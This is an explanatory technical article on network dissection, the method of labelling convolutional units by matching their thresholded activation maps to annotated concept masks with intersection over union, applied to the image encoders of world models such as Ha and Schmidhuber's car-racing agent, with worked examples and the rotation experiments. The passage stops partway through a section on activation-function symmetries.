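# Network dissection of world-model encoders: labelling visual units from their activation maps

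## Convolutional units, activation maps and world-model encoders

Network dissection is a method for identifying what individual parts of an image-processing neural network respond to. A neural network is a chain of simple arithmetic steps whose constants, called weights, are set by training on examples. In an image-processing network, much of this arithmetic runs in parallel channels, each of which turns an image into a small grid of numbers that are high where some pattern occurs and low elsewhere. Network dissection uses many images in which people have marked the regions showing concepts such as "grass" or "car". It finds the concept whose regions best match a channel's high values and labels the channel with that concept if the match is good enough.

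Researchers first used network dissection on image classifiers, which sort photographs into categories. A world model predicts how an environment changes, often given an agent's actions. In a driving game, for example, it might predict where the road will be in the next frame. Many world models begin with an image-processing network much like the front half of a classifier, so network dissection can run on them almost unchanged. It is harder to say how much we can learn about the world model from the labels, and this depends on how such a network handles an image.

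### One frame through four layers

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a world model on a car-racing game viewed from above. The part of the model that processes images is small enough to follow by hand. Its input is one frame of the game, shrunk to 64×64 pixels. Each pixel is three numbers between 0 and 1, for red, green and blue, so a frame is 12,288 numbers.

The first layer has 32 filters. Each filter is a block of 48 weights (4×4 positions by three colours) plus a constant called the bias. The computer lays the filter over the top left corner of the frame, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, and adds up the products and the bias. It then moves the filter two pixels to the right and repeats the calculation, continuing across and down the frame. This sliding operation is a convolution, and the two-pixel step is its stride. A filter four pixels wide, moving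 in steps of two, fits into 64 pixels at 31 places, so each filter produces a 31×31 grid of sums.

The ReLU function (short for rectified linear unit) then replaces every negative sum by zero and leaves the others alone. In symbols, filter *k* gives at row *i* and column *j* the value

$$a_k(i,j) = \max\Big(0,\; b_k + \sum_{c,u,v} w_k(c,u,v)\, x_c(2i+u,\, 2j+v)\Big)$$

where $x_c$ is the frame in colour *c*, $b_k$ is the bias, and the sum runs over the three colours and the 4×4 positions (*u*, *v*) inside the filter. The finished grid is an activation map. A unit is one such output channel, meaning one learned filter applied at every position of the image. In this layer a unit produces 961 values for each frame, all from the same 49 constants, and so it responds to the same pattern wherever the pattern turns up.

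Suppose a 4 × 4 filter reads only the green channel, with weight −1 in its left two columns, +1 in its right two, and no bias. Suppose also that the green value is 0.4 on the road and 0.8 on the grass. The filter's sum is zero on plain grass and on plain road. A patch with road on its left half and grass on its right half gives 8 × 0.8 − 8 × 0.4 = 3.2. The opposite edge of the road gives −3.2, which the ReLU turns into zero. On a straight stretch of road, this unit's activation map is therefore a bright line along one edge of the road and zero nearly everywhere else. Real filters are learned in training and need not be this simple.

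The second layer takes the 32 activation maps as input channels, just as the first layer takes the image's colours. Each of its 64 filters has 4×4×32 weights and slides over the maps with the same stride of two. Each value in this layer depends on a 4×4 block of positions in the first-layer maps. Each position covers a 4×4-pixel square of the image, and neighbouring squares start two pixels apart, so the block covers 10×10 pixels. This area is the value's receptive field, the part of the input image that can influence it.

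Two more layers work in the same way. Risi and Stanley (2019) reused the architecture in *Deep Neuroevolution of Recurrent and Discrete World Models* and gave its layer shapes. The last three columns below are calculated from those shapes.

| Layer | Units | Activation map | Receptive field of one value | Distance between neighbouring fields | Weights and biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 31×31 | 4×4 pixels | 2 pixels | 1,568 |
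| 2 | 64 | 14×14 | 10×10 pixels | 4 pixels | 32,832 |
| 3 | 128 | 6×6 | 22×22 pixels | 8 pixels | 131,200 |
| 4 | 256 | 2×2 | 46×46 pixels | 16 pixels | 524,544 |

These shapes are consistent with the published parameter counts. The four layers have 690,144 parameters, and the next step, which compresses the fourth layer's output into a short code, has 65,600. Together they make 755,744, the figure Risi and Stanley report for the encoder. Adding the decoder's 3,592,803 gives 4,348,547, the total Ha and Schmidhuber report.

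By the fourth layer, an activation map has only four cells. Each cell's receptive field covers about half the frame, and all four fields overlap in a central square 30 pixels wide, so one object in the middle of the picture can activate every cell. Late units can therefore combine information from much of the image, but they give little information about where anything is. Early units are limited by their small receptive fields, since a 4×4 patch can contain an edge or a colour but hardly a car. The strides also don't fit the frame exactly. The second layer's filters stop one column and one row short of the edge of the first layer's maps, so the rest of the model receives nothing from the last two pixel columns on the right or the last two pixel rows at the bottom.

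Other encoders differ in ways that matter for interpreting their units. The robot controller in *Learning Real-World Robot Policies by Dreaming* (2018) uses the same sequence of 4×4 filters, but its predictor treats the 2×2×256 block as a grid, which preserves some spatial layout during prediction. The encoder in *ARROW* (2026) follows DreamerV3, one of a widely used family of world models. It pads the edges so that each layer exactly halves the map, from 64 cells a side to 4. It also replaces ReLU with SiLU, a smooth function that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. An inactive unit outputs exactly zero with ReLU but not with SiLU, so researchers need to take more care in choosing a cutoff for when a SiLU unit counts as active.

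### The parts of a world model

Ha and Schmidhuber split their agent into three parts, V, M and C, for vision, memory and controller.

V contains the encoder, the part of a world model that turns an image into an internal representation. The encoder flattens the 2×2×256 values of its last convolutional layer into a list of 1,024 numbers. Two further sets of weights turn this list into 32 means and 32 spreads, which define 32 bell curves, and a random draw from each curve gives a code, *z*. The encoder and a decoder, which rebuilds the frame from *z*, together form a variational autoencoder. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the two together on frames from 10,000 runs of the game with random actions. They penalised the squared difference between each frame and its reconstruction, and added a second penalty that limits how much information *z* can carry.

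M is the transition model, which computes the next internal state from the current one and, usually, an action. Here it is an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a hidden state *h* of 256 numbers from one time step to the next. From the current code, action and hidden state, it produces a probability distribution for the next code, $P(z_{t+1} \mid a_t, z_t, h_t)$, as a mixture of five bell curves. M therefore predicts the encoder's 32 output numbers one frame ahead, not pixels, and the decoder is needed to turn that prediction into a picture.

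C is a single linear map from the 288 numbers in *z* and *h* to the steering, acceleration and braking. An evolutionary algorithm tuned its 867 parameters. Only C's training used the game's reward.

The complete agent averaged 906 ± 21 points over 100 random tracks, where 900 counts as solving the task. A controller with access to *z* alone averaged 632 ± 251 and wobbled on the road; adding a layer to the controller raised that to 788 ± 141. Ha and Schmidhuber credit the complete agent's higher score to the predictive information in *h*. They may be right, but Risi and Stanley list a score of 870 ± 120 for a version whose recurrent network had random weights, so the scores alone don't show how much the controller relied on learned prediction.

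Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *One Lens, Many Worlds*, generalise this picture for software that has to handle many kinds of world model. Besides a starting state and a way of sampling, they require two components, an encoder and a transition model:

$$z_t \sim q(z \mid o_t, s_{t-1}), \qquad s_{t+1} = \tau(s_t, z_t, a_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation, such as a game frame, $s_t$ is a running state and $a_t$ is the action, if the model takes one. Everything else is optional, including a decoder, a reward predictor, a predictor of whether the episode continues, and components that choose actions or estimate their long-run value. The model in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), the second in the Dreamer family, predicts the image, the reward and the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. The survey *World Models* (2026) uses MuZero to show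 that a world model doesn't need a decoder. MuZero predicts reward, value and policy without reconstructing observations, and it reached superhuman play in Go, chess, shogi and Atari. Some world models have encoders without convolutions, and these encoders have no units in the sense used here.

In the general formula the encoder's output depends on the earlier state as well as the current frame, but convolutional units usually depend only on the frame. Ha and Schmidhuber's encoder takes only one frame as input. In *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, the convolutional network processes the image first, and a later, non-convolutional network combines the result with the recurrent state. With both designs, a researcher can therefore feed in unrelated still images and record the activation maps, as with a classifier.

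During imagination, the model runs forward without new frames and does not use the encoder. The transition model's prediction replaces *z* at each step, so the convolutional units affect the imagined future only through the starting state they helped to set.

The training objective that shapes the units also varies between models. Ha and Schmidhuber finished training V before they trained M, so reconstruction shaped the units in their encoder and prediction did not. MuZero trains its encoder without a reconstruction target. Risi and Stanley used the architecture of the car-racing model but evolved all three parts together for driving score, also without a reconstruction target, and reached 903 ± 72. They then froze the evolved encoder and trained a decoder on its codes. This decoder could rebuild recognisable track images, whereas one trained on the codes of the random starting networks could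 not. Selection for driving score alone had evidently led the encoder to include information about the track in its code, though this experiment does not show which units carried it.

The phrase "world model" also has a narrower meaning. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) use it only for an internal representation from which a simple function can recover the state of the world. They point out that a network like Ha and Schmidhuber's does not necessarily contain a world model in this sense. It has a module that makes predictions, but what that module represents has to be determined empirically.

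### Why label single units

M and C work only from the encoder's past and present codes. If the encoder discards something, no later part of the model can predict it or act on it, except by estimating it from the rest of the scene. This is a good reason to start with the encoder when studying what information a world model uses.

The obvious way to check is to look at reconstructions, as Ha and Schmidhuber did. In a second game, based on the shooter Doom, their V reproduced an irrelevant brick pattern on the side walls and sometimes got the number of monsters wrong. In the racing game, it failed to reproduce road tiles that matter for the task. They attribute this to training V without information about the task, and suggest that training it jointly with an M that predicts rewards might direct it towards the relevant parts of the image, but would make it harder to reuse.

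However, a blurred reconstruction doesn't show which stage lost the information. The road tiles may never have activated any unit, or a unit in the second layer may have responded to them clearly, only for the compression from 1,024 numbers to 32 to discard the response. The decoder could also have caused the blur. Labels on individual units could help distinguish these cases because they apply layer by layer. They also need no decoder, so they would be available for a model like MuZero's too. Unlike the 32 numbers in *z*, an activation map keeps some information about position, so it can be laid over the frame and compared with the region where the road is.

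A label such as "road edge" describes what a unit responds to, but it does not show that the model uses road edges. The next layer's weights on that unit might be close to zero, or another unit might supply the same information, so that the first makes no difference. To test whether the unit matters, a researcher has to intervene on it. Challagundla and colleagues build their software around this distinction. One operation records an activation during a run, and another overwrites it, for example with zero, and replays the run to measure the effect on the model's predicted future.

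Li and colleagues describe a case from language in which a neuron responded to a feature but the network may not have used that response. Radford and colleagues trained a network in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and one of its neurons tracked the reviewer's sentiment as well as the best purpose-built methods of the time. Nobody seems to doubt that the neuron responds to sentiment, but later work questioned what role it played in the network's predictions, and Li and colleagues regard the results as unclear.

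The sentiment neuron was also a lucky find, since information need not sit in single units. Suppose the outputs of two units are 5 + *p* + *q* and 5 + *p* − *q*, where *p* is how sharply the road bends, *q* is how far the car has drifted from the centre, and both lie between −1 and 1. Neither unit should be labelled "bend", because each changes just as much with the drift. Half their sum, minus 5, is exactly *p*. A linear probe, which is a linear model trained to read a quantity from many units together, would therefore recover the bend perfectly, while a search through the units one at a time would find only two responses that mix bend with drift. Li and colleagues describe this as a choice of which "simple functions" to allow, either only the value of a single neuron, as with the sentiment neuron, or, more broadly, any linear combination of neurons. Their survey of earlier work includes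 a network trained on sequences of Othello moves, in which a fairly simple function mapped the activations, taken together, to the state of the board.

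## How an activation map becomes a label

Network dissection labels units one at a time, so it would miss the road bend that a linear probe detects from two units together, but it runs automatically once someone has labelled the images. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, based the method on segmentation, the task of marking which pixels of an image show a given thing. They treat a unit's activation maps as a rough segmentation of some concept and score them against every concept on a long list. This takes only forward passes through the network, without training or gradients.

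### Broden, the labelled image set

The list of concepts comes from the labelled image set. Bau and colleagues assembled Broden, short for "broadly and densely labelled dataset", from five existing collections and added colour names.

| Category | Source of the labels | Concepts | Average number of images per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | ADE, Pascal-Context | 584 | 491 |
| Scene | ADE | 468 | 38 |
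| Part | ADE, Pascal-Part | 234 | 854 |
| Texture | Describable Textures Dataset | 47 | 140 |
| Material | OpenSurfaces | 32 | 1,703 |
| Colour | Computed from pixel values | 11 | 59,250 |

Most object, part and material labels mark individual pixels. Scene and texture labels apply to whole images, so the concept mask for "bedroom" covers every pixel of every bedroom photograph. A unit's scene or texture score therefore reflects whether it is active in the right images, regardless of where in those images it is active. For colour, a program gives every pixel one of eleven common colour names. According to lecture slides from the University of Cambridge, Broden contains 63,305 images, which would mean the average colour name appears in about 94% of them.

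A pixel can have several labels. For example, a black pixel labelled "left front cat leg" in Pascal-Part has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black" in Broden. Bau and colleagues merged synonyms across the collections, dropped positional words such as "left" and "top", and blocked 29 overly general synonyms, such as "machine" for "car". They kept only labels with at least ten images.

Each remaining concept defines one segmentation task, and Bau and colleagues test every unit on 1,197 of them, so a layer of 256 units produces 306,432 scores. But the counts in the table add up to 1,376. The extended version of the paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), gives the same table and the same total of 1,197 without explaining the difference. Perhaps some words occur in more than one category, but that is a guess.

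The vocabulary limits what the method can find. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit that matches an understandable concept will score badly if Broden doesn't include that concept. A low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the unit responds to nothing in particular.

### Turning activation maps into masks

The computer runs every image *x* through the network and collects the activation map $A_k(x)$ of each unit *k*. It then pools all the values of one unit, over all positions and all images, and finds the activation threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5% of them exceed:

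$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$$

A unit in the second layer of the car-racing encoder produces 14×14 = 196 values per frame, or 196,000 over 1,000 frames. The threshold $T_k$ is the level that only the highest 980 of these values (0.5%) exceed. A fourth-layer unit produces four values per frame, so only 20 of its 4,000 values exceed its threshold.

A separate threshold for each unit removes differences of scale. If one unit's activations are all twice as large as another's, its threshold is twice as large too, and the same positions count as active. Every unit is active at the same share of positions over the whole set, but that share can vary from frame to frame. For example, the second-layer unit's top 980 values might all come from ten frames, leaving it inactive in the other 990.

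The definition fails for units that are rarely active. A ReLU unit can output exactly zero at more than 99.5% of positions, in which case no threshold leaves 0.5% of its values above it. Setting $T_k = 0$ would make such a unit active at every pixel of every image, because the published formula for the mask, given below, also counts values equal to the threshold as active. Software that runs the method therefore needs a special rule for these units.

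An activation map is usually coarser than the concept masks, so the next step is to enlarge it. Each value goes at the centre of its receptive field in the image. Bilinear interpolation fills in the pixels between these centres with a weighted average of the four surrounding values. For a pixel that lies a fraction *u* of the way down and *v* of the way across from one centre to the next, the enlarged map is

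$$S_k = (1-u)(1-v)\,A_k(i,j) + (1-u)v\,A_k(i,j{+}1) + u(1-v)\,A_k(i{+}1,j) + uv\,A_k(i{+}1,j{+}1)$$

The centres in the second layer are four pixels apart. If every value in one column of the map is 2 and every value in the next column is 6, the four pixels between the two columns of centres get 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5.

Using the receptive-field centres matters here because the encoder does not pad its edges. The leftmost centre is five pixels from the left edge of the frame, and the rightmost is seven pixels from the right edge. Stretching the map to the edges of the frame would shift its outer values by those distances, enough to move the response to a small object off its concept mask. The choice of enlargement function has some effect even on photographs. CSAILVision's *NetDissect Lite*, a quicker version of the code, uses a faster function that gives slightly different results, according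 to its documentation.

The last step is to compare the enlarged map with the threshold, which gives the unit's own mask:

$$M_k(x) = \{\text{pixels where } S_k(x) \ge T_k\}$$

With $T_k = 5$, the mask in the example above would contain only the pixel with the value 5.5. Since the 0.5% rule applies to the original map, the share of active pixels in the enlarged map can be somewhat above or below 0.5%. After enlargement, a single very high value puts many pixels above the threshold, while a value barely above the threshold puts only a few there.

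### Scoring the overlap

Write $L_c(x)$ for the concept mask of concept *c* in image *x*. The score of unit *k* for that concept is the intersection over union:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The numerator is the number of pixels in both masks, and the denominator is the number in at least one. A score of 1 means the masks coincide in every image, and 0 means they never overlap.

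The formula adds up the pixels over the whole set before it divides. The alternative would be to calculate a score for each image and average the scores, but this would handle false alarms badly. Consider three frames:

- In frame A, an enemy covers 100 pixels and the unit is active on 100, with 80 in common. The IoU for this frame is 80/120, or about 0.67.
- Frame B has no enemy, but the unit is active on 200 pixels.
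- Frame C has no enemy, and the unit is inactive.

Frame C scores 0/0, which is undefined, so an average has to leave it out. Frame B scores 0, which brings the average of A and B down to 0.33, and it would still score 0 if the unit were active on only one pixel. Averaging only over frames that contain an enemy would avoid both problems, but the result would be 0.67 however often the unit was active in frames without one. The set-wide formula gives 80/(120 + 200) = 0.25. With one false pixel in frame B instead of 200, it would give 80/121, or about 0.66. Frame C adds nothing to either sum.

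Summing also weights images by area, so an image in which the enemy covers 1,000 pixels counts for more than one in which it covers ten, whereas an average would treat them alike. This makes sense for a threshold that applies to the whole set, since the unit may be active in only a few images. However, a unit can miss most of the small enemies and still score well by matching the large ones.

Bau and colleagues sum only over images that have at least one label in the same category as *c*. In Broden, material labels come only from OpenSurfaces. A unit might respond to a wooden table in an ADE image, where nobody marked any materials, and it would be wrong to count that response as a mistake. The restriction excludes such images when the concept is a material. It doesn't correct for missing labels within a category. If Pascal-Context's annotators ignored an object that ADE's annotators marked,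 a unit's response to that object in a Pascal-Context image still lowers its score for that object.

### A unit that is mostly red but gets the label "enemy"

Suppose a researcher dissects a unit on 1,000 frames of a simple game. Each frame is 64×64 pixels, which gives 4,096,000 pixels in all. The unit's masks cover 20,480 of these pixels, or 0.5%. Every frame has both object and colour labels, so the sums for both categories run over all the frames.

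| | "Enemy" | "Red" |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels in the concept mask | 40,960 | 81,920 |
| Pixels shared with the unit's mask | 12,288 | 16,384 |
| Pixels in either mask | 49,152 | 86,016 |
| IoU | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Share of the unit's active pixels that show the concept | 60% | 80% |
| Share of the concept's pixels where the unit is active | 30% | 20% |

The unit gets the label "enemy", although more of its active pixels are red than show an enemy. This happens because IoU also depends on how much of the concept the unit covers. If *p* is the share of active pixels that show the concept and *r* is the share of the concept's pixels that are active, then

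$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{IoU}} = \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

For "enemy" this gives 1/0.6 + 1/0.3 − 1 = 4, and for "red" it gives 1/0.8 + 1/0.2 − 1 = 5.25. A smaller number means a better score, so "enemy" scores better. Red covers twice as many pixels as the enemies do, so more of it falls outside the unit's active pixels. Even if all the unit's active pixels were red, the score for "red" would only rise to 20,480/81,920 = 0.25, the same as for "enemy".

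"Enemy" may not be the wrong label. The unit might respond to a red shape that enemies usually have, in which case neither "red" nor "enemy" describes it well. But someone who reads only the label would not suspect that colour was involved, and would probably expect the unit to respond to a blue enemy. The counts don't show whether it would. Since 60% and 80% add up to 40% more than the whole, at least 40% of the active pixels must be both red and part of an enemy, and the two concepts can't be told apart on those pixels.

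NetDissect Lite outputs a file with the best concept in each category for every unit, so the runner-up can still be recorded. "Enemy" is an object and "red" is a colour, so this file would list both scores. Charts usually show only the one-word label.

A score of 0.25 would be high for a real network. On the project's web page, Bau and colleagues show 30 units selected from three scene classifiers. The units match houses, dogs, trains, plants and airplanes. Their scores range from 0.058 to 0.293, and only two are above 0.25.

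### Detectors and unique detectors

Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if its IoU with that concept exceeds 0.04. This is a low threshold, but well above chance. With the sizes in the game example, a unit would pass it for "enemy" with an overlap of 2,364 pixels, so about 88% of its active pixels could lie outside enemies. Enemies cover 1% of all pixels, so a randomly placed mask of the same size would overlap them by about 205 pixels, for an IoU of roughly 0.003.

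Bau and colleagues give no deeper justification for the 0.04 cutoff, but they report that other cutoffs change how many detectors each network has while leaving the ranking of the networks stable. This supports using the cutoff to compare networks. It gives little support to the label of a single unit that scores 0.05, which needs other evidence, such as ratings by people who look at the unit's most active image regions. The cutoff is also harder to pass for very large concepts, because a unit active on so few pixels cannot cover much of them.

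A unit can pass the cutoff for several concepts, as the one in the game does for "enemy" and "red". Bau and colleagues count only each unit's highest-scoring concept. They then summarise a layer by its number of unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts among these top labels.

Several units in a layer can match the same concept, so the number of unique detectors can be much smaller than the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues developed the method at MIT CSAIL, and the project site has results pages for individual layers. In MIT CSAIL's *102/256 units covering 64 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, 102 of the layer's 256 units are detectors, but they match only 64 different concepts. Six of these units have the label "grass", with scores from 0.04 to 0.13. The layer in MIT CSAIL's *101/384 units covering 38 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* has almost as many detectors but only 38 unique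 ones, and nine of its units have the label "grass".

When we count distinct concepts, many near-copies of one detector don't make a layer look rich, but the count still depends on the layer's size. Bau and colleagues widened the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, from 256 units to 768 and removed the fully connected layers after it. The new network had more unique detectors at about the same accuracy. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 and 2,048 units, did not significantly increase the number of unique detectors. They suggest that AlexNet may have reached a limit on how many concepts it can separate, or that the task needs no more.

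The top-label rule can also hide concepts. If the unit in the game example is the only one in its layer with a score above 0.04 for "red", the layer has no unique detector for "red", because the rule labels that unit "enemy". So a concept's absence from such a summary is only weak evidence that no unit responds to it.

### Other thresholds, other labels

Later versions of the method changed the threshold and the source of the masks. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) applied the method to generative adversarial networks, whose generators turn random numbers into pictures. A generator's units are active before the picture exists, so they compared each unit's activation map with the finished picture. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) covers both a scene classifier and generators.

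| | *Network Dissection* (2017) | *GAN Dissection* (2018) | *Understanding the Role of Individual Units* (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | One per unit, exceeded by 0.5% of values | One per unit and concept, chosen to be as informative as possible | One per unit, exceeded by 1% of values |
| Concept masks | Existing annotations, plus computed colours | Segmentation network | Segmentation network, plus computed colours |
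| Condition for a match | IoU above 0.04 | IoU above 0.05 and pixel accuracy above 0.75 | IoU of at least 0.04 |

The 2018 threshold needs some explanation. For each unit and each concept, Bau, Zhu and colleagues try different levels *t* on a separate set of images and keep the one that maximises a ratio:

$$t_{k,c} = \arg\max_t \frac{I(S_k > t;\; L_c)}{H(S_k > t,\; L_c)}$$

At each pixel, the unit is either active or not, and the concept is either present or not. The joint entropy *H* measures the total uncertainty about these two facts, and the mutual information *I* measures how much knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. The ratio *I*/*H* is 0 if the facts are independent and 1 if each determines the other.

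This can change the label. Here is the game unit again, with invented overlaps for two lower thresholds. The last two columns give the ratio *I*/*H*.

| Active pixels | Enemy overlap | Red overlap | IoU, "enemy" | IoU, "red" | Ratio, "enemy" | Ratio, "red" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 (0.5%) | 12,288 | 16,384 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 40,960 (1%) | 24,576 | 32,768 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
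| 81,920 (2%) | 32,768 | 57,344 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.34 |

With a fixed threshold at 0.5% or 1%, the label is "enemy". If the threshold can instead be chosen separately for each concept from 0.5%, 1% and 2%, "enemy" does best at 1%, with an IoU of 0.43, and "red" does best at 2%, with an IoU of 0.54. The label then becomes "red", although the unit and the frames are the same. A threshold at 0.5% tests only the unit's strongest responses, whereas the 2018 rule selects the concept the unit can mark best at any level. Both are reasonable tests, and a report should give the threshold used for each label.

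The table also shows why scores from different versions aren't comparable. Between the 0.5% and 1% rows, the mix of enemy and red among the active pixels stays the same, but both scores rise by more than two thirds. The 2020 version doubled the share of active values but kept the cutoff at 0.04, so a weaker match can pass. The scores in *GAN Dissection*, such as 0.34 for a unit that matches dining tables, are higher partly because the threshold is tuned to the concept.

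The pixel accuracy condition in *GAN Dissection* adds little for small objects. If pixel accuracy has its usual meaning of the share of all pixels on which the two masks agree, the game unit scores 99.1% for "enemy" at the 0.5% threshold, because most pixels are in neither mask. A unit that was never active would score 99%. The condition can only exclude a unit when the masks cover a large part of the image.

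### Masks from a segmentation network

The images a GAN generates come with no annotations, so in 2018 Bau, Zhu and colleagues got their masks from a separate segmentation network, trained on annotated photographs to predict what each pixel shows. This network could recognise 336 object classes, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. The 2020 version used the same kind of network for the scene classifier as well, on photographs the classifier had not seen in training.

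A segmentation network applies its whole vocabulary to every image, so the 2020 formula sums over all positions in all images instead of only images with labels in the right category. Researchers can also use as many images as they like. Among the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 scene classifier, Bau, Zhu and colleagues found matches for 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

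The "part" concepts in that list include the top, bottom, left and right halves of each object's bounding box, which were added to find units that specialise in parts of objects. With 335 object classes, these halves would account for 1,340 of the 1,452 part concepts in the 2020 version. Some "part" labels may therefore mean only that a unit responds to the upper half of an object.

The masks now contain the segmentation network's mistakes. Bau, Zhu and colleagues reported in 2020 that the network's mean IoU is 54.2% for materials but only 28.8% for parts and 23.4% for objects. If its mask for some object has an IoU of 0.234 with the true region, a unit that marked the true region perfectly would score only 0.234. Errors can also inflate a unit's score when the unit responds to the same misleading texture as the segmentation network, and this can't be detected from the score alone.

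The problem gets worse when the images differ from the photographs used to train the segmentation network. In *GAN Dissection*, an older type of GAN that produced distorted bedrooms appeared to have units for "sky", "ground" and "building". Bau, Zhu and colleagues attribute these labels to segmentation errors, and most of the labels disappeared when units associated with unrealistic images were excluded. They also describe a unit in a living-room generator that responded consistently to the white bands at the top and bottom of letterboxed images. This unit got no confident label because the segmentation network had no class for that shape.

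Frames from a simple 2D game differ at least as much from photographs of kitchens and bedrooms, so a segmentation network of this kind would be a poor choice for them. It is also unnecessary if the researcher has access to the game's code, because the program that draws an enemy can record which pixels it drew, giving an exact mask.

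## Evidence that the labels describe the units

Network dissection takes the highest of 1,197 scores for each unit, so it finds a best match even for a unit that responds to nothing in particular. A label therefore needs evidence beyond its score. Bau and colleagues asked people whether the labels fitted, and tested whether random mixtures of units would match concepts just as well.

### Ratings by people

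The ratings covered all five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5, of an AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of photographs of 205 kinds of scene. Bau and colleagues recruited raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each unit, a rater saw 15 images with the unit's most active regions highlighted, together with a word or short phrase. The rater then answered yes or no to whether the phrase described most of the highlighted regions.

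For comparison, Zhou and colleagues used phrases that people had written in an earlier study. Three people had described each unit's top patches, and the most common description became the unit's phrase. If all three disagreed, the phrase came from whoever was most confident. Other raters then judged whether the phrase was valid, and only units with a valid phrase counted as interpretable. In the final round, raters saw human phrases and automatic labels in random order without knowing which was which.

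| Layer | Interpretable units | Human phrases that raters accepted | Automatic labels that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

Labels are usually acceptable in the last layer but not in the first. Nearly all the interpretable units in conv1 respond to colours or textures, and Bau and colleagues say Broden has suitable words for only a minority of them. Texture labels remain weak even in conv5, where raters accepted 75% of the labels for object units and 86% for scene units, but only 39% for texture units. Raters accepted 96% of the human phrases for the same texture units, so the units had describable patterns that the automatic labels missed.

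A label and a human phrase sometimes differ without either being clearly wrong. The method labelled one conv4 unit "crosswalk", where people had written "horizontal lines". A rater who sees 15 crosswalks could accept both, so a yes/no answer doesn't show which property the unit responds to.

The percentages also leave out the units that people could not describe, 62 of them in conv5. The raters saw only each unit's strongest responses, so they would accept the label "dog" for a unit that responded most strongly to dogs but only a little less strongly to anything furry.

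### Comparing units with random mixtures

Even an accurate label might not mean the unit is special. Szegedy and colleagues claimed in earlier work that individual units in high layers are no easier to interpret than random linear combinations of them. If so, a researcher who finds a "car" unit could have found something equally meaningful by mixing all the units in random proportions.

Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 units of conv5. At each position in the image, these units produce a list of 256 numbers, $f(x)$. Multiplying the list by a random orthogonal matrix *Q* gives 256 new numbers:

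$$r = Q f(x), \qquad f(x) = Q^{T} r$$

Each new channel is a weighted sum of all the old units, with the same weights at every position. *Q* is a rotation, and its transpose $Q^T$ undoes it. If *g* is the rest of the network, a network that computes $g(Q^T r)$ gives the same outputs as before.

An example with two units shows how rotation affects the labels. Suppose one unit is active exactly on cars and the other exactly on trees, each on 1,000 pixels, with the same spread of values and no overlap. Rotating by 45 degrees replaces them with their difference and their sum, both divided by √2. The difference, cars minus trees, is negative on trees, so its highest 1,000 values still mark the cars. The sum is equally high on both, so its highest 1,000 values include about 500 car pixels and 500 tree pixels. Its IoU with each concept is therefore about 500/1,500, or 0.33. The two new channels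 together still contain all the information, but neither has its highest 1,000 values only on trees.

A rotation can also separate information that the units mix. The two units in the driving example, with outputs 5 + *p* + *q* and 5 + *p* − *q*, both mix the bend in the road with the car's drift. The same 45-degree rotation gives one channel that depends only on the bend and another that depends only on the drift. So a rotation could raise or lower the number of clean matches, depending on how training distributed the information across the units.

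Fully rotating AlexNet's conv5 representation reduced the number of unique detectors by 80%. Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations and found that larger rotations reduced the number more. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and found a drop in both.

They also checked that a network can learn from the rotated channels in practice. They froze AlexNet's convolutional layers and retrained the layers above from scratch, once with a random rotation in between and once without. Accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it. A network can thus perform about as well with far fewer units that match concepts.

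This is good evidence against the claim by Szegedy and colleagues, at least for these networks and concepts. Training aligned some of the information with individual units, so searching unit by unit finds matches that random directions would mostly miss. But the experiment compares units only with random mixtures of units. A mixture chosen to match a concept, such as a linear probe, could still do better than any single unit.

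MIT CSAIL's *49/384 units covering 17 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* gives the results for conv4 after a full rotation, which replaces each unit with a random mixture of units. About 13% of these mixtures still count as detectors. Only seven have object labels, with scores of 0.05 or 0.06, while at least 11 match the texture "grid", with scores up to 0.17. Since a random mixture can easily match a common texture, a texture label is weak evidence that a unit is special, even when its score is well above the 0.04 cutoff.

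Zhou and colleagues compared the best unit for each of five concepts with the best rotated channel. The units usually did better. For heads, however, the top images of the rotated channel looked very consistent, even though its IoU over the whole image set was lower. The human ratings relied on top images of this kind, so a person who saw only those images might have accepted this mixture of units as a head detector too.

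### Why units rather than other directions

The rotation experiment doesn't explain why training should favour individual units. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) suggest in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* that the cause is the activation function, such as ReLU, which a layer applies to each unit's value separately.

They consider the invertible matrices *A* that can move from one side of the activation function σ to the other, so that some matrix *B* satisfies

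$$\sigma(Ax) = B\,\sigma(x) \quad \text{for every } x$$

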